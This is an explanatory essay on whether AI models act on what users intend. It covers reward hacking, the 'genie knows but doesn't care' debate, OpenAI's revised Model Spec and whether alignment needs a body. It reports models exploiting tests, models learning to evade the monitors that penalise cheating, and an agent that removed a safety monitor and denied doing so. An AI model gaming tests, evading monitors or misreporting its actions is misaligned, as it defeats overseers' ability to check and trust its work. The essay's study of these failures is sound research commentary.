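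Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR recommends using the monitor to find flaws in the tests and then fixing those flaws. Anthropic had more success telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. Reward hacking then no longer went against instructions, so training didn't reinforce disobedience along with it. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and the method has known gaps.

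### The genie that knows

The worry that a machine might know what people want and not act on it is older than these models. Sceptics about the dangers of AI used to argue that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also understand its instructions. They thought a machine that took "make people happy" to mean drugging everyone would be too confused to pose much of a threat.

Rob Bensinger, another writer associated with MIRI, replied in his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He accepted that a superintelligent machine would understand what people meant, but argued that its programmers would have to give it a goal at the start, when it understood very little, and would probably get that goal slightly wrong. As the machine became more intelligent, it would learn what they had really wanted, but nothing in its goal would make it act on that knowledge. The programmers could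 not fix this by instructing it at the start to adopt the right goal once it was intelligent enough, because they would have to express that instruction, too, in terms the early machine could apply.

People can likewise understand evolution without sharing its aim. A MIRI research agenda points out that when people learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, they don't decide that contraception is abhorrent.

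Ten years later, GPT-4 was following ordinary requests sensibly, and some people thought this refuted MIRI. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a more careful claim. He agreed that MIRI had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values and had always thought getting AI to care about them would be hard. But he argued that MIRI had also expected trouble specifying those values in a form a machine could use. Nate Soares of MIRI had illustrated this problem with Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room because the order left out most of what he cared about.

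Barnett thought that GPT-4 had made this second problem look much easier. Anyone could describe an outcome to it, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. GPT-4 gave these judgments openly, so they could serve as a specification in a way that knowledge hidden inside a machine could not. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes. He also read Bensinger's title differently from most people, taking it to mean that the genie cares a great deal about the goal it was given and is indifferent only to what its makers meant by it.

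According to Barnett, the usual reply is that the fears were always about motive. Soares has written that most of the difficulty lies in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal, rather than in choosing the goal. If so, a model's good answers about right and wrong show that it has the knowledge everyone expected it to have, but do not help solve the main problem.

The evidence from reward hacking supports Barnett on one point. When o3 answers "no" to a question about the user's intention, developers can use that answer as a judgment of its plan, and METR considers it an obvious strategy to train models on such judgments. But Barnett's specification also has to remain reliable when models are trained to satisfy it. A judge that agrees with people about ordinary cases may go wrong once another system is trained to maximise its scores. Models that learned to evade their monitors are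 an early example.

Language models also differ from Bensinger's genie in the order in which they learn. The genie's programmers have to set its goal before it understands them. A language model learns a great deal about what people mean in pretraining, before anyone trains it to do anything, as the probes on Kwon's base models suggest. Developers can therefore try to attach its behaviour to a concept of intention it already has. This removes one of Bensinger's reasons for expecting failure, but developers still need a grader that can tell whether the model has done what the user intended, and even experts may struggle to tell when the code is difficult.

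It is also unclear whether o3 has a goal as definite as the genie's. As far as METR could tell, o3 worked honestly in more than 99% of runs on the larger collection of tasks. A genie that cared only about its score would presumably have cheated wherever it could, although those tasks gave o3 fewer chances to cheat.

### Intent in OpenAI's rulebook

Developers now address intention in the guidance they train models on. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that its models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec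 Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to intent "the foundation of this approach". OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A new part of the Spec covers how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what someone wants.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec that warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, fails in cases its users didn't foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he may regret it, but it shouldn't act as if he had already decided not to send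 it. When a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the possible meanings, ask, or suggest something safer.

One rule directly relevant to reward hacking is that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a test or simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. If models sometimes exploit tests because they think the tests are games, this rule rejects that justification. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects should count too. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases.

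Mowshowitz also criticizes the new Spec for no longer separating lapses from lack of trying. The old Spec listed execution errors and misaligned goals as separate sources of risk, while the new one combines them as failures that originate with the model. The results from Kwon and METR support him, because a plain instruction largely fixed the birdhouse replies but barely affected o3's exploits.

A clearer rulebook can't by itself close the gap between recognising what a user wants and doing it, since o3 could already recognise that some of its plans were not what the user wanted. It may help more by giving graders a better standard to score against. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook, called the Spec, and is testing new ways to train them on its values. A week before publishing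 the Spec, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

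## How far the human cases apply to models, and whether alignment needs a body

Flawed tests and graders can explain why a model acts against a user's wishes, but the lack of a body might also contribute. A language model has never needed food, felt pain or depended on anyone, and some researchers think that caring about others develops from having something at stake oneself. People who lack a sense, a limb or a feeling provide the closest human evidence on this question, but they are only partly comparable to models.

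### What each learner has to go on

The first table shows which sources of evidence each learner has. The rows for models cover only the evidence in their initial training data, before any training on people's ratings or on tasks.

| Learner | Language | Conversation | Sight | Other senses | Own action | Own feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted adults | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
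| People born blind | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deaf children who sign late | Late | Late | Yes | Little or no hearing | Yes | Yes |
| People born without typical arms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few or no hand actions | Yes |
| People who have never felt pain | Yes | Yes | Yes | All but pain | Yes | All but physical pain |
| Text-only models | Vast amounts | Only other people's | No | No | No | None known |
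| Multimodal models | Vast amounts | Only other people's | Recorded images | Some recorded sound | No | None known |

The second gives examples of what each tends to get right and wrong.

| Learner | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted adults | The usual colours of animals | Some altered false-belief stories |
| People born blind | "Sparkle" and "peek"; why two stop signs match | The colours of animals; whether hippos have fur |
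| Deaf children who sign late | Often, why someone acted on a mistaken belief | Standard false-belief tasks |
| People born without typical arms | Hand actions in ordinary films | Often, arm actions shown as moving dots |
| People who have never felt pain | Pain in a face | How much a fall hurts, with no face or cry to go by |
| Text-only models | How pleasant a word is; what a shopper doesn't know | How much an action uses each part of the body; often, what the shopper will do |
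| Multimodal models | Questions about touch, taste and smell | Turning shapes in the mind; feelings, unless asked about them |

Each group of people lacks one or two kinds of evidence, whereas a text-only model has only one kind.

### The argument from blindness

People often cite what blind people know about colour as a reason to think that language models could know it too. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

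1. People born blind have adequate concepts of many things that only sight can reveal.
2. They got those concepts from language.
3. Text gives a model the same evidence that language gave them.
4. A model can learn from that evidence without the other advantages that blind people have.

If all four are true, a text-only model can have adequate concepts of the same things.

The first premise holds for verbs of light and for judging how the colours of invented objects will vary, but not for the colours of animals. Most of the blind volunteers hadn't learned animal colours from talk, so the argument can't show that models learn them from text.

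The second premise is true only of the last step in the learning. A blind woman must have learned what she knows about scarlet from other people's words, but she understood those words partly through her other senses.

A model's evidence differs from a blind person's in kind and in amount. Written text leaves out tone of voice and whatever the speaker was pointing at, but it includes encyclopedias and web designers' colour codes, which few people hear read aloud. According to Xie and Alanwar, a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, and a large language model is trained on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many. At 238 words a minute, a typical speed for reading non-fiction, it would take about three years to read 400 million words without a break, and more than three thousand years to read a thousand times as many.

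This matters most for facts that people seldom mention. Suppose that somebody states the colour of an axolotl once in every 100 million words, at random. The chance that a learner who takes in $n$ words will come across it at least once is

$$1-e^{-n/100{,}000{,}000}.$$

A person who takes in 30 million words has a 26% chance of coming across a fact that appears about once per 100 million words, and a person who takes in 400 million has a 98% chance. A model trained on 400 billion words will encounter the fact about 4,000 times. The third premise therefore understates the case for models on rare facts. But more text doesn't help with facts that nobody writes down, which may be why models did badly at rating how much an action uses the legs or the mouth.

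The fourth premise is the weakest, because blind people have at least four advantages that a model trained on text alone lacks. They have other senses and goals of their own. They may be born with useful expectations, for instance that other creatures want things. And when they say something odd, other people can correct them.

These advantages don't all matter equally. Touch and hearing help a lot with shape, texture and movement but very little with colour, so the analogy with models is closest for colour. Goals also matter little for colour, though they could matter a lot for understanding what people want. Inborn expectations would help explain how people learn so much from so few words. A model without them might reach similar knowledge by reading more.

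Models get plenty of correction, but of a narrow kind. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, doubted that a model could learn what dolphins are from having its guesses corrected in sentences like "Sharks are fish but dolphins are ___". BERT, a model from 2018, completed "Squirrels are" with "mammals" but "A squirrel is a" with "bird", and it answered the two forms of the question inconsistently for more than half of 31 animals. A child who called a squirrel a bird would hear why it isn't one. Current models rarely make such mistakes, which suggests that many small corrections to wording can produce something much more like knowledge of animals.

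The four premises therefore give only moderate support to the conclusion, and more for colour than for shape or movement. The first two alone refute the claim that nobody can have an adequate concept of something they can't sense. But researchers no longer need to use blind people's knowledge to infer what models have learned, because they can test the models directly.

A similar argument about beliefs and intentions is weaker in one way, because people have always had other evidence about minds besides language. But a lack of language seems to delay people's understanding of false beliefs more than a lack of sight does. This strengthens the argument, because models have more language than any other kind of evidence.

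### Understanding what someone wants

The claim that alignment needs a body could mean that a system needs one to understand what people want, to care about it, or to check its understanding against the world. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a swindler can understand his victim without caring about him, and a devoted nurse may still need to look at the chart to check what a patient needs.

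In their work on understanding, Lake and Murphy argued that the words of language models are "too weakly linked to the desires, goals, and beliefs" that people express. In one example, someone at dinner is handed the wrong knife and says, "I was hoping for a butter knife." The speaker starts with a goal and puts it into words, and the listener has to infer the goal from those words and fetch something short and blunt. The chatbots of 2020 only reacted to what users typed, while systems with goals, such as flight-booking programs, had very limited language. Today's agents use language fluently and carry out long tasks, so this part of the criticism is out of date.

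Lake and Murphy didn't think a camera or a robot body would be enough to solve the problem. They took a program that recognised ordinary umbrellas perfectly and tested it on photographs of animals, such as frogs and monkeys, sheltering from the rain under leaves and flowers. It failed on every one, typically ranking "umbrella" 181st out of 1,000 possible labels. For some pictures, labels such as "volcano" and "walking stick" ranked higher. The program had learned what umbrellas look like but not what they are for, which a picture doesn't directly show. Someone born blind who heard that a frog was holding a leaf over its head in the rain would understand at once that it was using the leaf as an umbrella.

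Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems have to share concepts before they can share values, a position between those who think alignment needs a body and those who don't. Young children think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult who both want to share the juice fairly will therefore disagree about how to do it. An AI system could go wrong in the same way. One image classifier learned to label pictures "wolf" if they had snow in the background, so if someone had used it to watch for wolves, it would have detected snow instead.

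Rane and colleagues think people can usually assume they share a concept like *apple* because they have had similar sensory and social experiences. They want AI systems to ground language in the senses and to refine their concepts by talking with people. The wolf example supports conversation more than sensory grounding, because the classifier had learned from pictures and they misled it. A remark such as "that's only snow" would have identified the mistake, if the classifier had been able to use it.

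People also share concepts less fully than they suppose. Xie and Alanwar describe a study which found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that everyone else meant the same. People can evidently talk about penguins despite these differences, so concept alignment can't require identical concepts, only enough overlap for the task at hand and some way of noticing when the overlap is too small. Blind and sighted people have both when they talk about colour, although their experience of it is very different.

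The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024) that linguistic communication is necessary, though not sufficient, for robust value alignment when aims are complicated. He imagines a game in which one player picks a number, the other guesses it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. The players want the same thing, but the guesser will usually fail because she doesn't know the number, which the other player could tell her in one word. Watching what people do is a poor substitute for asking them, because many different aims can explain the same behaviour, and in an emergency there may be no time to watch.

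LaCroix's claim is compatible with the view that alignment needs both language and a body, since he doesn't argue that a body is unnecessary. He also denies that language models have the linguistic ability he has in mind, partly because he thinks they learn form without meaning. But he allows that a merely functional understanding of language could be enough to close some of the information gaps that cause misalignment. By that standard, a model that works out what a teammate doesn't know and tells him already has some of what is needed.

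People born without arms can often infer an actor's state of mind from his hand movements, which counts against the claim that understanding intent requires a body with all the usual parts. Deaf adults without a shared language show that a complete body is not enough for understanding false beliefs. But no human case shows that a learner without a body could understand intent, so that evidence has to come from models. When models wrongly predict what a shopper will do, a reminder of what she knows largely corrects some models, which is hard to explain if their errors come from a lack of shopping experience.

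### Caring about it

The argument that caring requires a body starts from homeostasis, the process by which a living thing keeps conditions such as its temperature and blood sugar within the range it needs to survive. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who describes feelings as expressions of flourishing or distress "as they occur in mind and body". On this approach, a baby's cry signals that its homeostasis is at risk, and a robot could have a comparable state of distress. A robot vacuum that returns to its charger when its battery runs low already does something similar in a very simple way.

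In 2019, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building machines on this principle. According to the summary in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), a machine that had to keep a "virtual body" within a viable range would become vulnerable in something like the way living things are. It would try to preserve itself, and it might come to empathise with others. In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, proposed artificial empathy as a way to prevent antisocial robots. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) continues this line of work.

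The step from vulnerability to empathy is the difficult one. Suppose that a care robot's battery is 20 points below its preferred level, and that a thirsty patient's distress measures 30 points. The robot tries to keep down the total

$$D = d_{\text{robot}} + \lambda\, d_{\text{patient}},$$

where $\lambda$ is how much the patient's distress counts for the robot. If it charges its battery first, $D$ is $30\lambda$. If it fetches a drink first, it uses 5 points of power, and $D$ is 25. It will therefore fetch the drink only if $\lambda$ is more than about 0.83.

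A robot with $\lambda$ at zero will leave the patient thirsty, even though it has a body, needs and something to lose. A robot with no needs of its own would fetch the drink for any $\lambda$ above zero, because it has nothing else to weigh. In this example the body supplies only the term for the robot's own needs, which compete with the patient's needs. Alignment depends on the link between the robot's state and the patient's, which *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) puts at the centre of its approach. But designers could also give a program without a body a term for the patient's distress.

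Supporters of embodied care could reply that a number in a formula doesn't amount to caring, and that concern for others is more dependable when it draws on one's own feelings. The people who have never felt pain reacted less strongly than others to films of accidents, which gives this reply some support. Lacking one feeling doesn't seem to have made them indifferent to other people. But they could still draw on grief, fear and affection, so we can't tell from them whether someone with no feelings at all would care about anyone.

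Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that motivation doesn't have to come from a living body. In their view, survival is just one long and difficult goal among others. To be motivated, a system only has to rank some states of the world above others, and that ranking can come from outside, for instance from people's ratings of its answers. They are writing about intelligence, and they say an uncaring program that only follows instructions could be intelligent. Such a program might also be intent-aligned, since Christiano's definition doesn't mention feelings.

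Controlling a body doesn't ensure that a system will follow instructions, either. Xie and Alanwar tested systems that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. One type completed the instructed task in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task, but in 0% when the scene's layout pointed to a different task. It had apparently learned to rely on the layout and ignore the words. When the instruction and layout conflicted, a second type completed the instructed task in 28% of trials and neither task in 42%. How these systems used an instruction depended on what their training had made useful.

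LaCroix's argument suggests that an assistant may not have to care very much. He treats alignment as a version of the principal–agent problem from economics, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal. The problem arises when the agent has knowledge the principal lacks, when it can act unobserved, or when no third party can verify what happened. In economists' models, if none of these is true, the principal can provably write a contract that makes even a selfish agent do exactly what the principal wants.

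A contract of that kind needs a benefit the agent wants or a penalty it fears, and it isn't obvious what a language model wants or fears. Rewards play a similar part during training, where LaCroix's emphasis on information fits the evidence well, because models learn to exploit tests that can't distinguish an exploit from an honest solution. But once a model is in use, it may act where nobody is checking, and its behaviour then depends on what it is trying to do.

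The claim that caring takes a body is therefore the least supported of the three. Swindlers have bodies and feelings, so having both does not guarantee concern for others. No human case tests whether such concern could exist without any feelings. Current language models are a poor test too, because developers have rewarded them for passing tests as well as for being helpful.

### Checking it against the world

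A system that understands a request and tries to fulfil it can still be wrong about what the person meant or about whether it has succeeded. It needs some contact with the world beyond its training text to detect these mistakes.

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, tested two kinds of contact, talking to the user and seeing a picture. Their system turns a request in ordinary language into "drives" for a robot. A drive is a number that measures how urgently something needs doing and falls to zero when it is done. For a request to arrange apples by colour, with red on the right of the table, one drive was

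$$\max(0,\ 0.5 - x_{\text{red}}),$$

where $x_{\text{red}}$ is the red apple's position from left to right. At 0.2 the drive is 0.3, and anywhere beyond 0.5 it is zero.

The researchers wrote 45 vague requests, such as "Place the apples where they belong", for three tasks. A language model rewrote each request as a full description of the task, with or without a picture of the intended result, and with or without questioning the user until the user was satisfied. The researchers then measured how close in meaning each description was to one they had written themselves.

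When the model couldn't ask questions, a picture brought its descriptions reliably closer to the ideal for two of the three tasks. Asking questions helped the model find out what someone wanted much more than a picture did, as LaCroix would expect. After a conversation, its descriptions were close to the ideal with or without a picture. The picture then mainly reduced the number of rounds of questions the model needed, from an average of 4.5, and sometimes as many as 11, to an average of 3.

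The user's approval didn't guarantee that the robot would have the right drives. For the hardest task, stacking cylinders by size, an expert judged the drives invalid in 6 of 15 cases, mostly because the agreed description was still ambiguous. The system tended to produce different drives each time it processed an ambiguous description, and the researchers suggest using this variation as a sign that it should ask more questions. Even a valid drive can leave out something that matters. In the researchers' simplified form, the drive for the red apple would also be zero if the apple had rolled off the right side of the table. Anyone who saw the apple on the floor would notice the problem, but someone who had only read the description would have no reason to think of it.

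Ma and Narayanan argue that a system without a body can get this kind of contact from people's feedback and from software tools. They imagine an agent on a server that must earn a sum of money within a set time. It finds work online, writes code and adjusts its plans according to what sells. For tasks like these, feedback and tools already supply most of what a body would. For example, a programming agent can run its code and read the error message, which checks its work against something that doesn't depend on anyone's description.

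These checks can fail in two ways. The first is that the check may measure the wrong thing. A body wouldn't prevent this, since a robot can satisfy a badly written drive as easily as a chatbot can please a careless rater. The second is that the system may have the right evidence but not use it. When Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models images and text that disagreed, the models relied more on whichever was more reliable, but they adjusted only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many of their answers just copied the text.

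Second, some things can't be checked from a server. Ma and Narayanan's agent has a human partner who transfers the money and gets past websites that block bots, so it relies on someone else's body when it needs one. They also concede that intuition about physical things may require a body, though they don't think intelligence requires that intuition. A robot that lifts patients out of bed probably does need it, because it has to adjust its grip before anyone can comment. An assistant that advises a carer on lifting someone can ask what happened and suggest something else, if the carer notices what went wrong and mentions it.
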